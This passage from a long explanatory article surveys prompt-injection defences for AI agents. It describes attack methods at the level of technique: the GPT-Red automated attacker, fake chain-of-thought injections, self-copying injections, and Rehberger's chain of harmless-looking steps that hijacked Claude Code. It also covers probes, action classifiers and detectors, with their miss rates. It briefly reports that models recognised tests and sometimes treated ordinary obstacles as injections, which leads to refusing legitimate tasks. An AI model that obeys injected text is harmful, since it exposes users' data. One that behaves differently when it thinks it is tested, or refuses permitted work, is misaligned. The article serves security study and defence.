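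GPT-Red also attacked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini, in ten tasks that each involved stealing data. An ordinary GPT-5.5 with the same tools matched GPT-Red on the easier tasks and then stalled, while GPT-Red went on to succeed at harder ones. The test was small, with only three runs per attacker, but together with the vending machine case it shows that GPT-Red's skill extends beyond the environments it trained in.

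During training, an early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that OpenAI calls the fake chain of thought. Reasoning models write notes to themselves as they work, and the planted text imitates those notes so that the model mistakes the attacker's claim for its own earlier conclusion. This is a clear case of the role confusion measured by Ye and colleagues, who had found the same attack independently. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that outside researchers had used a very similar attack in a winning entry to a contest OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found the attack first, and its paper acknowledges the concurrent work. Either way, outsiders found the idea without anything like OpenAI's compute, but only OpenAI could train its closed models to resist it.

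### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI and the press have published failure rates for GPT-5.6 that range from 0.05 per cent to more than 20 per cent, but these rates come from different sets of attacks. All are calculated per attempt or attack, not per scenario.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Kind of injection | Share that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's attempts in held-out direct environments | Direct | 0.05% | OpenAI |
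| Fake chain of thought | Direct | 4.1% | Wallace and colleagues |
| Fresh attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Indirect | Under 4% | Wallace and colleagues |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Not specified | Under 23% | MIT Technology Review |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Indirect | 11% to just under 50% | Wallace and colleagues |
| Human attacks from the competition, replayed | Indirect | 0% | Wallace and colleagues |

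The 0.05 per cent is an average over everything GPT-Red tried, including weak attempts, and covers only attacks typed in by the user, so we can infer very little from it about an agent that reads a stranger's email. OpenAI's post gives a looser figure for the fake chain of thought, below 10 per cent, compared with more than 95 per cent on GPT-5.1. The 23 per cent is high partly because those attacks were chosen for their strength, and more than 90 per cent of them had worked on GPT-5. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives 3.8 per cent, probably a more exact version of the paper's "below 4%".

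For someone deciding whether to let an agent read their mail, the rows on indirect injection matter most. At 3.8 per cent per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 independent attempts. Real failures probably cluster in certain scenarios, so some tasks would be much safer than this rate suggests and others less safe. The rates on held-out material are higher still, although Wallace and colleagues point out that ambiguous cases and grading errors keep any model from a perfect score. The replayed human attacks are a static test, and the 0 per cent result shows that such a test can now reveal little about a model with this training.

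The tests also put GPT-Red at a disadvantage. It could try drafts on GPT-5.6 and revise them, but it was trained against GPT-5.5 and earlier models. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself might well do better. University researchers use PISmith this way, training a separate attacker for each defence. However, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 without the other protections its products include, so real attackers should find it harder to get through.

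OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 kept all its normal capabilities and didn't start refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI made all these measurements itself. It won't release GPT-Red because criminals could use it, so outsiders can't repeat the tests with the same attacker.

### What GPT-Red misses

GPT-Red had less training on images and on attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation. MIT Technology Review reports that it isn't very good at either, and that human attackers would have few problems with multi-turn attacks. OpenAI still employs human red-teamers, and sometimes gives GPT-Red a human-devised attack and asks for every variation on it.

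Another gap in the threat model is that GPT-Red normally edits one tool response or a few files, whereas a real attacker could send three emails and plant a web page, each harmless by itself. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which spreading the instructions over several steps made attacks more successful.

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that automated attackers had found injections that copy themselves. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, describes cases in which an agent carried out the attacker's task and also copied the injection into an outgoing email, a file or a code comment. Another agent that later read the email could copy the injection again. OpenAI's examples show one agent reproducing the text, not a chain of infected agents, and the company saw no effects outside simulated tools.

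CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) adds detail from OpenAI's post. The discovery was made in June during the adversarial training of GPT-5.6. In the email and file cases, both the attacker and the victim were research models based on GPT-5.4-mini. In a longer attack that led an agent through a series of Slack messages, both were copies of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's researchers had themselves set the goal of making the agent repeat the attack somewhere public.

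The idea of self-copying injections predates OpenAI's post. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described injections that spread between mailboxes, and a research worm called Morris II later demonstrated self-copying prompts in email assistants. OpenAI added evidence that a trained attacker can produce them on demand in several kinds of task. It has since made self-copying one of the goals in GPT-Red's training, so its future models will have been exposed to such attacks before release. One advantage of an automated attacker is that once somebody thinks of a new goal, it can produce thousands of attacks with that goal.

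### More attacks, or more kinds of attack?

Thousands of examples may be less useful than their number suggests. He et al. compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to see which produced better training data. Each attacked two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task from AgentDyn, a set of multi-step agent tasks. The researchers kept every attack that worked and trained each model on each attacker's collection, once by supervised learning and once by reinforcement learning.

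They tested the trained models on 40 different pairings from AgentDojo, using three attacks that weren't used in training. One was a static attack that imitates the markers around chat messages. The other two, TAP and Genetic, use a language model to rewrite the injection after each failure, for about 250 tries per pairing. The table shows how many pairings the most successful of the three attacks broke.

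| Model and training | RL-Hammer: attacks collected | PISmith: attacks collected | Broken after training on RL-Hammer's | Broken after training on PISmith's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement | 4,282 | 7,132 | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen, supervised | 4,282 | 7,132 | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama, reinforcement | 1,671 | 1,783 | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama, supervised | 1,671 | 1,783 | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

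PISmith collected more attacks every time, and in three of the four setups its collection produced the weaker defence. But three of the four gaps are only one or two pairings out of 40. On Llama the collections were also nearly the same size, so those results provide little evidence about the effect of collecting more attacks. The larger collection produced a clearly weaker defence only on Qwen with reinforcement learning. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the researchers picked the 40 pairings because simple attacks already broke them on the undefended Qwen model, so the figures describe known weak spots rather than an agent's ordinary risk.

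Some of the difference in robustness may reflect how much the agents did at all, since an agent that does little for its user may also do little for an attacker. The undefended Llama model completed 40.2 per cent of its legitimate AgentDojo tasks, but only about 16 per cent after supervised training on either collection. Of the four trained Qwen models, the one that lost 19 pairings was the most useful, completing 60.8 per cent of legitimate tasks, while the one that lost 11 completed 54.6 per cent.

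He and colleagues think repetition explains at least part of the gap. An attacker that finds one successful trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, can earn reward by reusing it across tasks. Both attackers have safeguards against this that measure differences in wording, but RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it satisfied its safeguard by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

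To test the explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They turned the descriptions into vectors and looked for a small dictionary of basic strategies that could be combined to reproduce them. If X holds the vectors, D the dictionary and Γ the amounts of each strategy in each attack, they minimised

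½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α ‖Γ‖₁.

The first term penalises a dictionary that reproduces the descriptions badly, and the second penalises using many strategies at once. A language model then graded how fully the dictionary explained attacks outside the collection, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for RL-Hammer's dictionary levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen, and the score for PISmith's stayed flat or drifted down after the first few dozen training steps. Both attackers kept producing successful attacks, but the new ones mostly repeated old strategies.

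Their remedy, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for novelty. A successful attack earns a bonus of 1 − ES, where ES is the grade for how well the current dictionary explains it. An attack graded 0.9, which the dictionary explains almost completely, earns 0.1, while one graded 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, so the attacker gains nothing by writing gibberish. The researchers rebuild the dictionary regularly, so a new trick stops earning a large bonus once the dictionary can explain it. With this bonus, the grade on unseen attacks rose to about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama.

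PIPETTE also changes how the defender learns. Before each action, the agent reasons about whether that action serves the user's request, and the training gives feedback on individual tokens, much as SecOPD does. According to Help Net Security, on both small models, static attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded in less than 0.5 per cent of attempts, averaged over the attacks. The rewriting attackers broke at most 4 of the 40 pairings on each of the three models tested this way. The hardened Qwen model completed 65.0 per cent of legitimate tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.9 per cent, so it didn't become more robust by completing fewer of them.

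The remedy warrants caution too. The rewriting attackers ran on a 4-billion-parameter model, and a stronger model with a larger budget might get through more often. Nobody has checked the strategy grader against human judgement. Because PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the training method, its final score doesn't show how much the variety of attacks contributed.

Wallace and colleagues also saw attacks become repetitive in their early runs at OpenAI, with a far larger attacker. They dealt with this by varying the defenders instead of rewarding new strategies. The study by He and colleagues didn't test GPT-Red, so it isn't known which remedy works better.

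### Cheaper searches

GPT-Red's developers don't expect others to copy it soon. Christopher Choquette-Choo, one of the developers, told MIT Technology Review that training an attacker like GPT-Red is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do". Chen and colleagues, the Berkeley group behind SecAlign, agree that training an attacker alongside the defender is almost out of reach for anyone but the leading companies. Their alternative, SecPO, uses an off-the-shelf model to search for attacks instead of training an attacker.

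For each training example, a small Gemini model proposes eight versions of the injection. The model in training responds to all eight, and a second Gemini model acts as judge, scoring each response from 1 to 10 for how far it followed the injection. The best version goes into the next round with the judge's advice on how to improve it. After 30 rounds and 240 attempts, the strongest injection becomes the training example. Over 19,157 examples, this makes about 4.6 million candidate attacks, but the searches for a whole batch can run in parallel. Training Llama-3.1-8B this way took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, not counting the Gemini calls. That GPU time is less than a hundredth of what Gong and colleagues had estimated for adversarial training with GCG.

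SecPO also corrects a flaw in SecAlign's loss. There, the frozen copy reads the attacked input without any defence, so the comparison keeps pulling the new model back towards an insecure one. SecPO gives the frozen copy the clean input instead:

L = −log σ( β · log[ π(y₊ | x_inj) / π₀(y₊ | x_clean) ] − β · log[ π(y₋ | x_inj) / π₀(y₋ | x_clean) ] )

The symbols have the same meanings as in SecAlign's loss, except that x_inj is the input with the injection and x_clean is the same input without it.

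The omelette example shows the difference, with invented numbers. Suppose the model in training gives the recipe a log probability of −100 and the yoga answer −300. On the attacked input, the frozen copy gives the recipe −120 and the yoga answer −100, because the injection makes the yoga answer more likely. With β at 0.1, SecAlign's bracket is 0.1 × (20 + 200) = 22, so the loss is almost zero and training barely changes the model any further. On the clean input, which doesn't mention yoga, the frozen copy gives the recipe −100 and the yoga answer −400. SecPO's bracket is then 0.1 × (0 − 100) = −10, so the loss is about 10 and training keeps pushing the yoga answer's probability down. In a real run on Llama, SecAlign's loss brought the log probability of insecure answers down to about −400, and SecPO's brought it down to about −700.

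Chen and colleagues saved the injections from the Llama run and used them to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The training took only 7 hours on 8 GPUs. In the table, a case counts as broken if any of the allowed attempts succeeded.

| Test of Qwen3.6-27B | Attempts per case | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, Genetic | 800 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Text tasks, TAP | 800 | 100.0% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
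| Text tasks, PISmith | 10 | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo, Genetic | 800 | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP-Bench agent tasks, static | 1 | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

After training, the model completed 90.7 per cent of legitimate AgentDojo tasks, up from 89.7 per cent. It was also fairly resistant to injections close in subject to the user's request, which LocalAlign was designed to address. Attacks succeeded in 12.3 per cent of 481 such cases in DTaP-Bench, a collection of harder agent tasks, compared with 55.1 per cent for Meta-SecAlign.

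None of the injections in Qwen's training set had been tuned against Qwen, but Qwen still learned from this fixed list to withstand attackers that adapt. An approximate solution to the inner maximum, found once on a smaller model, seems to carry over to a larger one. Chen and colleagues have released the list, so anyone who runs an open-weight model can use it without repeating the search.

On DTaP-Bench, the open-weight model's 7.6 per cent compares with 20.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 in the group's own test and a published 8.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The three models ran in different agent software, which can change the result, so the figures can't be used to rank them. They still suggest that a university group can bring an open-weight model into the same range as the commercial models that preceded GPT-5.6.

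The AgentDojo test against the Genetic attacker used only 80 cases, so 8.8 per cent is seven cases. Chen and colleagues trained and tested Qwen with its reasoning switched off. The application has to label untrusted text correctly, as with Meta-SecAlign.

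## How often do attacks still succeed against trained models?

Published attack success rates for the same model can differ by a factor of 30 or more, depending on who wrote the attacks. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 0.5 per cent of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the end of 2025. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, a single attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. When Anthropic tested the model in a web browser in August 2026, 17.6 per cent of the attacks that reached it succeeded.

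The three figures can all be right because the tests used different attacks. The competition counted every attempt, including clumsy ones, whereas Gray Swan used attacks it rated very strong and Anthropic used attacks from professional red-teamers. It is therefore hard to judge a defence from its attack success rate alone, and the most informative tests keep the attacks the same while changing the defence.

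### Anthropic's browser evaluation

Anthropic's August test of Claude in Chrome comes close to doing that. Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude read pages, click links and fill in forms using the user's existing logins. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes two safeguards that work alongside the model's training.

The first is a set of probes, small classifiers that scan whatever Claude's tools return, such as the text of a page or an email. When a probe detects a likely injection, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. The second is an action classifier, which compares what Claude is about to do with what the user originally asked for and blocks the action if the two don't match.

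In the inbox example, suppose the stranger's newsletter contains an instruction to forward the other emails to an outside address. A probe might flag the newsletter as the agent reads it. If the probe misses it and the model follows the instruction, the action classifier might still flag the forwarding, because the user asked for a summary and forwarding mail isn't part of one.

The rates below are per attack, and they include only attacks that the model actually encountered.

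| Model | Safeguards added to training | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Probes from November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 | Current probes and action classifier | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Current probes and action classifier | 0.3% |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, the attack success rate without safeguards fell by nearly four-fifths. Training probably explains most of the drop, though Opus 5 is also more capable in general. By contrast, the November 2025 probes stopped only about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.5, a result that, taken alone, would suggest filters are hardly worth having.

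The current safeguards did much better, cutting the rate of successful attacks on Opus 5 from 3.8 per cent to zero. But Anthropic improved the probes and added the action classifier at the same time, and the published figures don't separate their effects. They also don't include Opus 4.5 with the new safeguards, which would have shown whether good filters can protect a weakly trained model. That is the question that matters most to a company selling filters for other people's models. The test does support the conclusion that Anthropic's training alone left a gap and that its own filters closed it for these attacks.

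Anthropic's counting method makes the improvement from training look somewhat larger than a user would experience. Anthropic leaves out cases where the agent never opens the poisoned page, and Opus 4.5 happened to encounter fewer of the attacks than the newer models did. If the success rates covered every attack launched, all of them would be lower, and Opus 4.5's would fall the most.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* appears to cover the same evaluation, as Anthropic reported it when it released Opus 5 in July. Across 129 browser scenarios, attacks on Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time. The figure for Sonnet 5, Anthropic's mid-range model, was lower, at 0.93 per cent, even though Opus 5 is more capable.

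In November 2025, Anthropic was still using an earlier evaluation that gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts at each environment. By August, no attack in it succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without probes or classifiers, and Anthropic retired it. In its replacement, the attack success rate is zero or nearly zero for every current model with safeguards on, so that test may not last much longer either. Anthropic says that professional red-teamers supplied the replacement's attacks, but doesn't say that they revised them in response to the new probes and classifier. If they didn't, these results show only how the full set of defences handles static attacks.

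### The newest models

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the model more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The summary of the *System Card* (2026), the longer safety document published with it, makes the slightly weaker claim that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation in the card.

The same summary describes a regression. When tested as an agent without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic evaluated and helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate. It is also more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions, at least in some settings. This doesn't contradict the injection results, because a malicious request from a user is misuse, not prompt injection. It suggests that resisting injected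 instructions and refusing harmful requests are separate skills, and that a developer can improve one while the other gets worse.

Resistance to prompt injection hasn't improved with every release either. Anthropic acknowledged in the card for Opus 4.8 that the model was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, including against prompt injection, as the personal site cozypet points out. A company that builds an agent on a developer's model can therefore lose some protection by upgrading.

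Cheaper models matter as well, because companies use them for bulk work. Anthropic launched its budget model, Haiku 5.5, in October. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that it largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of the remaining weakness was in graphical computer use, where the model works from a picture of the screen. Haiku 5.5 can also act as a coding assistant to Opus 5.5, in which case the weaker model may be the one that reads files from untrusted sources.

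Graphical interfaces were a weak point for earlier models too. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, single attack attempts on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, while attacks on it in a coding environment never succeeded. So an agent with a low average attack success rate can still be much easier to hijack in one type of work.

The reported figures for OpenAI are 99.99 and 97.13 per cent, both for GPT-6 Sol, the model that paying ChatGPT users received in October. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) takes the second figure from a blog's analysis of *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's safety card for the two models. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, attributes both figures to the card, so the two accounts agree.

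The 99.99 per cent score that Cross reports comes from a test of the instruction hierarchy. Cross presents it as the score against direct injection, but describes the test as covering commands in retrieved data as well as those from users. The 97.13 per cent score is for indirect injection.

GPT-6 Sol failed 0.01 per cent of the first test and 2.87 per cent of the second, which covered indirect attacks. GPT-6 Luna, the version for free users, failed 0.21 and 4.20 per cent. Neither report explains whether the indirect score counts single attempts or whole scenarios. If it counts attempts, roughly one in 35 attacks of the kind OpenAI used would still succeed against GPT-6 Sol.

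That figure doesn't clearly show much progress. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored above 97 per cent on several indirect prompt injection benchmarks, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). OpenAI may have made the tests harder between the two results, in which case an unchanged score would reflect an improvement.

The card also reports that in OpenAI's tests of whether its models respect warnings, the models increasingly recognised that they were being tested, and sometimes mistook an obstacle in the test for a prompt injection. A model that suspects it is being tested may be more careful than it would be with a real inbox, and one that often mistakes ordinary content for injections will sometimes refuse legitimate tasks.

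GPT-6 Sol is no longer the latest word from OpenAI, which released OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November.

Google's models are harder to rank. In May 2026, Wizwand's leaderboard for the LivePI benchmark, *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, listed attack success rates of 29.6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27.2 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex and 10.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The leaderboard doesn't state whether these are shares of attempts or of scenarios, and all three models are now old. But the order is consistent with the public competition, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate and a Claude model the lowest.

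Buyers can't directly compare the percentages that model developers publish on prompt injection. VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta disclose and found that they publish different kinds of documents and use different tests. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 drew on a benchmark from Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, an automated attack tool called Shade, and its own browser evaluation, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 used an internal test of connectors.

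### When the attacker tries again

Most of the rates above describe one attempt, but an attacker can send another email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The expression in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails. Raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k attempts fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds.

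Opus 5's 3.8 per cent without safeguards then rises to about 32 per cent over 10 attempts and 98 per cent over 100. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks. At that rate, an attacker would have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and about a 39 per cent chance in 1,000. A person can quite easily make 1,000 attempts on a public chatbot, by hand or with a program.

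These results depend on the assumption that attempts are independent, which can be checked against some published tests. The table applies the formula to the measured rate for one attempt and compares the result with what happened when attackers had more attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the single-attempt rates for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The other measurements are from The Decoder and VentureBeat.

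| Model and test, without added safeguards where stated | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

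The formula overestimates the attack success rate every time, most of all when attackers have many attempts. This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks always succeed in 38 of 1,000 scenarios and never in the rest. A single attempt at a random scenario would succeed 3.8 per cent of the time. Making 100 attempts at that scenario would have the same success rate, not the 98 per cent the formula predicts, because repetition doesn't help in scenarios where attacks never succeed.

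More generally, when p varies between scenarios but attempts at the same scenario are otherwise independent, applying the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k to the average p gives an upper limit on the average chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The formula's curve flattens as p rises, so the average of its values can't exceed its value at the average p.

That is less reassuring than it may sound, because users cannot tell whether their task is one of the vulnerable ones.

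Attackers who learn pull the other way. The exact chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k),

where p₁ is the chance that the first attempt works, p₂ the chance that the second works given that the first failed, and so on. A failure is a sign that the scenario may be a hard one, which makes the later terms smaller. But it can also teach the attacker something, which makes them larger. In the tests in the table, the first effect seems to have been stronger. GPT-Red shows how much the second can matter.

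None of these formulas allows for the possibility that the defender also learns. A company that watches its traffic can notice repeated strange emails from one sender and block the rest.

An attacker who doesn't care whom they hit can avoid the problem of hard scenarios by planting one injection on a popular page. If N agents read the page and each has probability p of obeying, the average number of victims is N × p, whether or not the outcomes are independent. At Fable 5's rate of 0.3 per cent with all safeguards on, 10,000 agents would mean 30 victims on average, if the attack was typical of those in Anthropic's test. It might well not be, since Anthropic checked its successful attacks by hand and found that they were all in low-severity scenarios.

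Repeated attempts also get past filters. VentureBeat reported an attack success rate of 78.6 per cent against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts, which fell only to 57.1 per cent with Anthropic's safeguards on. Those safeguards date from early 2026, and no comparable 200-attempt figure exists for the current ones in the browser evaluation.

### None of 720 attempts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company switched most individual and team users of its coding agent to auto mode in August. In this mode, the agent doesn't ask the user to approve each action. Instead, probes scan what it reads and an action classifier determines what it may do, much as in the browser extension.

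Anthropic commissioned a test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which used 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one 10 times against each model. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or fraud. No attacks succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, out of 720 attempts on each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, 5.83 per cent of attempts succeeded with OpenAI's automatic reviewer on, and 19.03 per cent with full access and no reviewer.

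These results are mainly evidence for Claude's training rather than for auto mode. With the safeguards switched off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded in only 0.09 per cent of attempts on average, or two in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models. That left almost no attacks for the classifier and probes to stop. OpenAI's reviewer faced many more attacks that would otherwise have worked, and it prevented about seven-tenths of them.

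Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Opus 4.7, which wasn't one of the models compared. Anthropic presents this as fair because every model faced attacks that were new to it. But attacks tuned to one model often fail on another, as Wallace and colleagues found with GPT-Red, and a real attacker targeting Opus 5 will practise on that model. All the models' rates, including GPT-5.6 Sol's 19 per cent, are therefore probably lower than a determined attacker would achieve.

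Later Claude models may have had a further advantage. Anthropic never saw these 72 scenarios, but its training library may include other attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.7, and training on those could have helped the later models resist attacks that exploit the same weaknesses.

The true success rate could also be above zero even though no attack succeeded in the test. If all 720 attempts were independent, a true rate of 0.4 per cent would produce no successes about 6 per cent of the time. But the ten attempts at each scenario are closely related, so it is safer to treat the test as 72 separate trials. On that basis, if a model had a weakness in 4 per cent of scenarios, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that no attack succeeded.

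The comparison with OpenAI has two smaller limitations. Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser connection, so the test did not include either company's own browser protections. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change the result.

Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, while noting how big the claims were.

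### An attack on auto mode

Less than two weeks after auto mode became the default in Claude Code, Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, published an attack on it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that Rehberger got the tool, using Opus 5 in auto mode, to run his code in up to 80 per cent of attempts. The user only had to ask for a summary of a web page.

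The attack was a chain of steps that each looked harmless. The page led Claude to download an archive of files, including a program supposedly needed to read them. Claude refused to run a stranger's program, as it had been trained to, and wrote its own instead, as Rehberger had expected. Claude's program relied on a standard component, but it loaded a file of Rehberger's instead because of an old weakness in how such programs find their components.

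Willison (2026) describes Rehberger as one of the most credible researchers in the field and points out that in a few cases Claude noticed something was wrong and tried to stop the harmful code, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

The 80 per cent figure is the highest success rate Rehberger saw, for one attack that he built for this particular target, so it can't be an estimate of how often web pages hijack Claude Code in general. Collab365's *A Claude Code test exposes Auto Mode limits* notes that the sample was small and that the result has not been independently confirmed. If the result holds up, it shows that one capable person could find a reliable way past both the training and the filters of a system that had just stopped all 720 attempts against it.

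The two results are compatible, because Trajectory Labs used attacks it had tuned to an older model, whereas Rehberger adapted his to the system he was attacking. His attack also lacked much of what the defences look for. Training and probes both target instructions in untrusted text, but Rehberger relied mostly on setting up the page so that Claude's own sensible decisions led to the wrong outcome. The action classifier then had to judge a program that Claude had written itself, for a purpose that matched the user's request.

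For the same reason, multiplying the failure rates of separate layers would probably understate how many attacks get through. An action that looks innocent enough to fool the model is likely to look innocent to a classifier too, and attackers will look for such actions. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research test the auto-mode classifier with synthetic attacks, and after improvements the classifier missed 7 per cent of them. If a model fell for 3.8 per cent of injections, multiplying the two rates would suggest that about 0.27 per cent of attacks get through both layers, but that assumes the classifier misses the resulting actions at random.

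Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives Anthropic's reply in more detail. Anthropic regards auto mode as a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, and doesn't expect the classifier to catch a determined chain of individually harmless steps. In Anthropic's view, the real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and controlling which network addresses it can reach. Crosley agrees with this view.

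The reply is consistent with the small print of the August announcement, where Anthropic said auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommended that people still review high-stakes changes themselves. It is less consistent with the prominence Anthropic gave to a result of zero.

Even isolation, the recommended kind of protection, has failed in practice. The security firm PromptArmor used a prompt injection to make Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, send out private data through an Anthropic address that the isolation rules allowed. VentureBeat reports that the attack worked on both a small Claude model and the stronger Opus 4.5.

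Anthropic's best argument for auto mode is that people do the same job badly. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of the permission requests they see. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a plainly dangerous command, and the testers caught it 13.6 per cent of the time. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than they would have at work, but the difference is very large. The commands were also obviously dangerous, unlike the steps in Rehberger's chain.

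On that evidence, most people who were clicking through approvals are probably safer with auto mode. They are also likely to give the agent longer tasks with less supervision, which Anthropic promotes as a benefit. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. Many users of those apps probably haven't isolated the agent or restricted its network access.

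## How well do add-on detectors work?

Anthropic built its detectors, the probes and the action classifier, for its own models. A company that runs an agent on another model, or doesn't want to depend on its model's developer alone, can buy a detector or download one for free.

### Where a detector sits

When a detector flags something, the operator decides whether the application blocks the item, removes the offending passage, asks the user, or just keeps a record.

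In the inbox example, a detector could sit in any of four places. It could check the input, which is the user's request for a summary, but it would then catch only a direct injection and miss the one in the newsletter. It could check the tool results, which are the three emails, after the mail tool fetches them and before the model reads them. It could check the output, such as the finished summary or an attempt to forward an email, before anything takes effect. Or it could sit in a gateway, a separate service that carries all the traffic between a company's applications and the models they use. A gateway lets a security team apply the same rules to every application, but it can't check what an agent's tools do outside that traffic.

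*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit from Meta that combines several of these checks. In one example, an agent planning a holiday reads a review site where an attacker has hidden an injection. PromptGuard 2, a small classifier, scans the page, and the toolkit drops the page if the classifier flags it. If PromptGuard 2 misses the injection and the agent starts collecting the user's chat history, AlignmentCheck should stop the run before any data leaves. AlignmentCheck is a larger language model that reads the agent's reasoning as it works, and it should detect that collecting chat history has nothing to do with planning a holiday. A third component, CodeShield, looks for security flaws in code that the agent writes.

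AlignmentCheck was still experimental when Meta released the toolkit in April 2025. It also relies on signs of the attack appearing in the agent's reasoning, and training methods such as SecOPD may remove those signs.

### How a small classifier works

The simplest detectors look for known phrases and patterns. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the rules in prompt-shield, Munirathinam's own open-source detector, on three public sets of attacks that were not used to design it. The rules caught 64.0, 55.2 and 85.2 per cent of the attacks. They caught about 92 per cent of those that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only 35 to 45 per cent of subtler indirect injections, which can read like ordinary office requests and contain no telltale words for a rule to match.

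A trained classifier can also recognise attacks that use new wording. One such classifier, PromptGuard 2, is a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a small language model for labelling text. The larger of its two versions has 86 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

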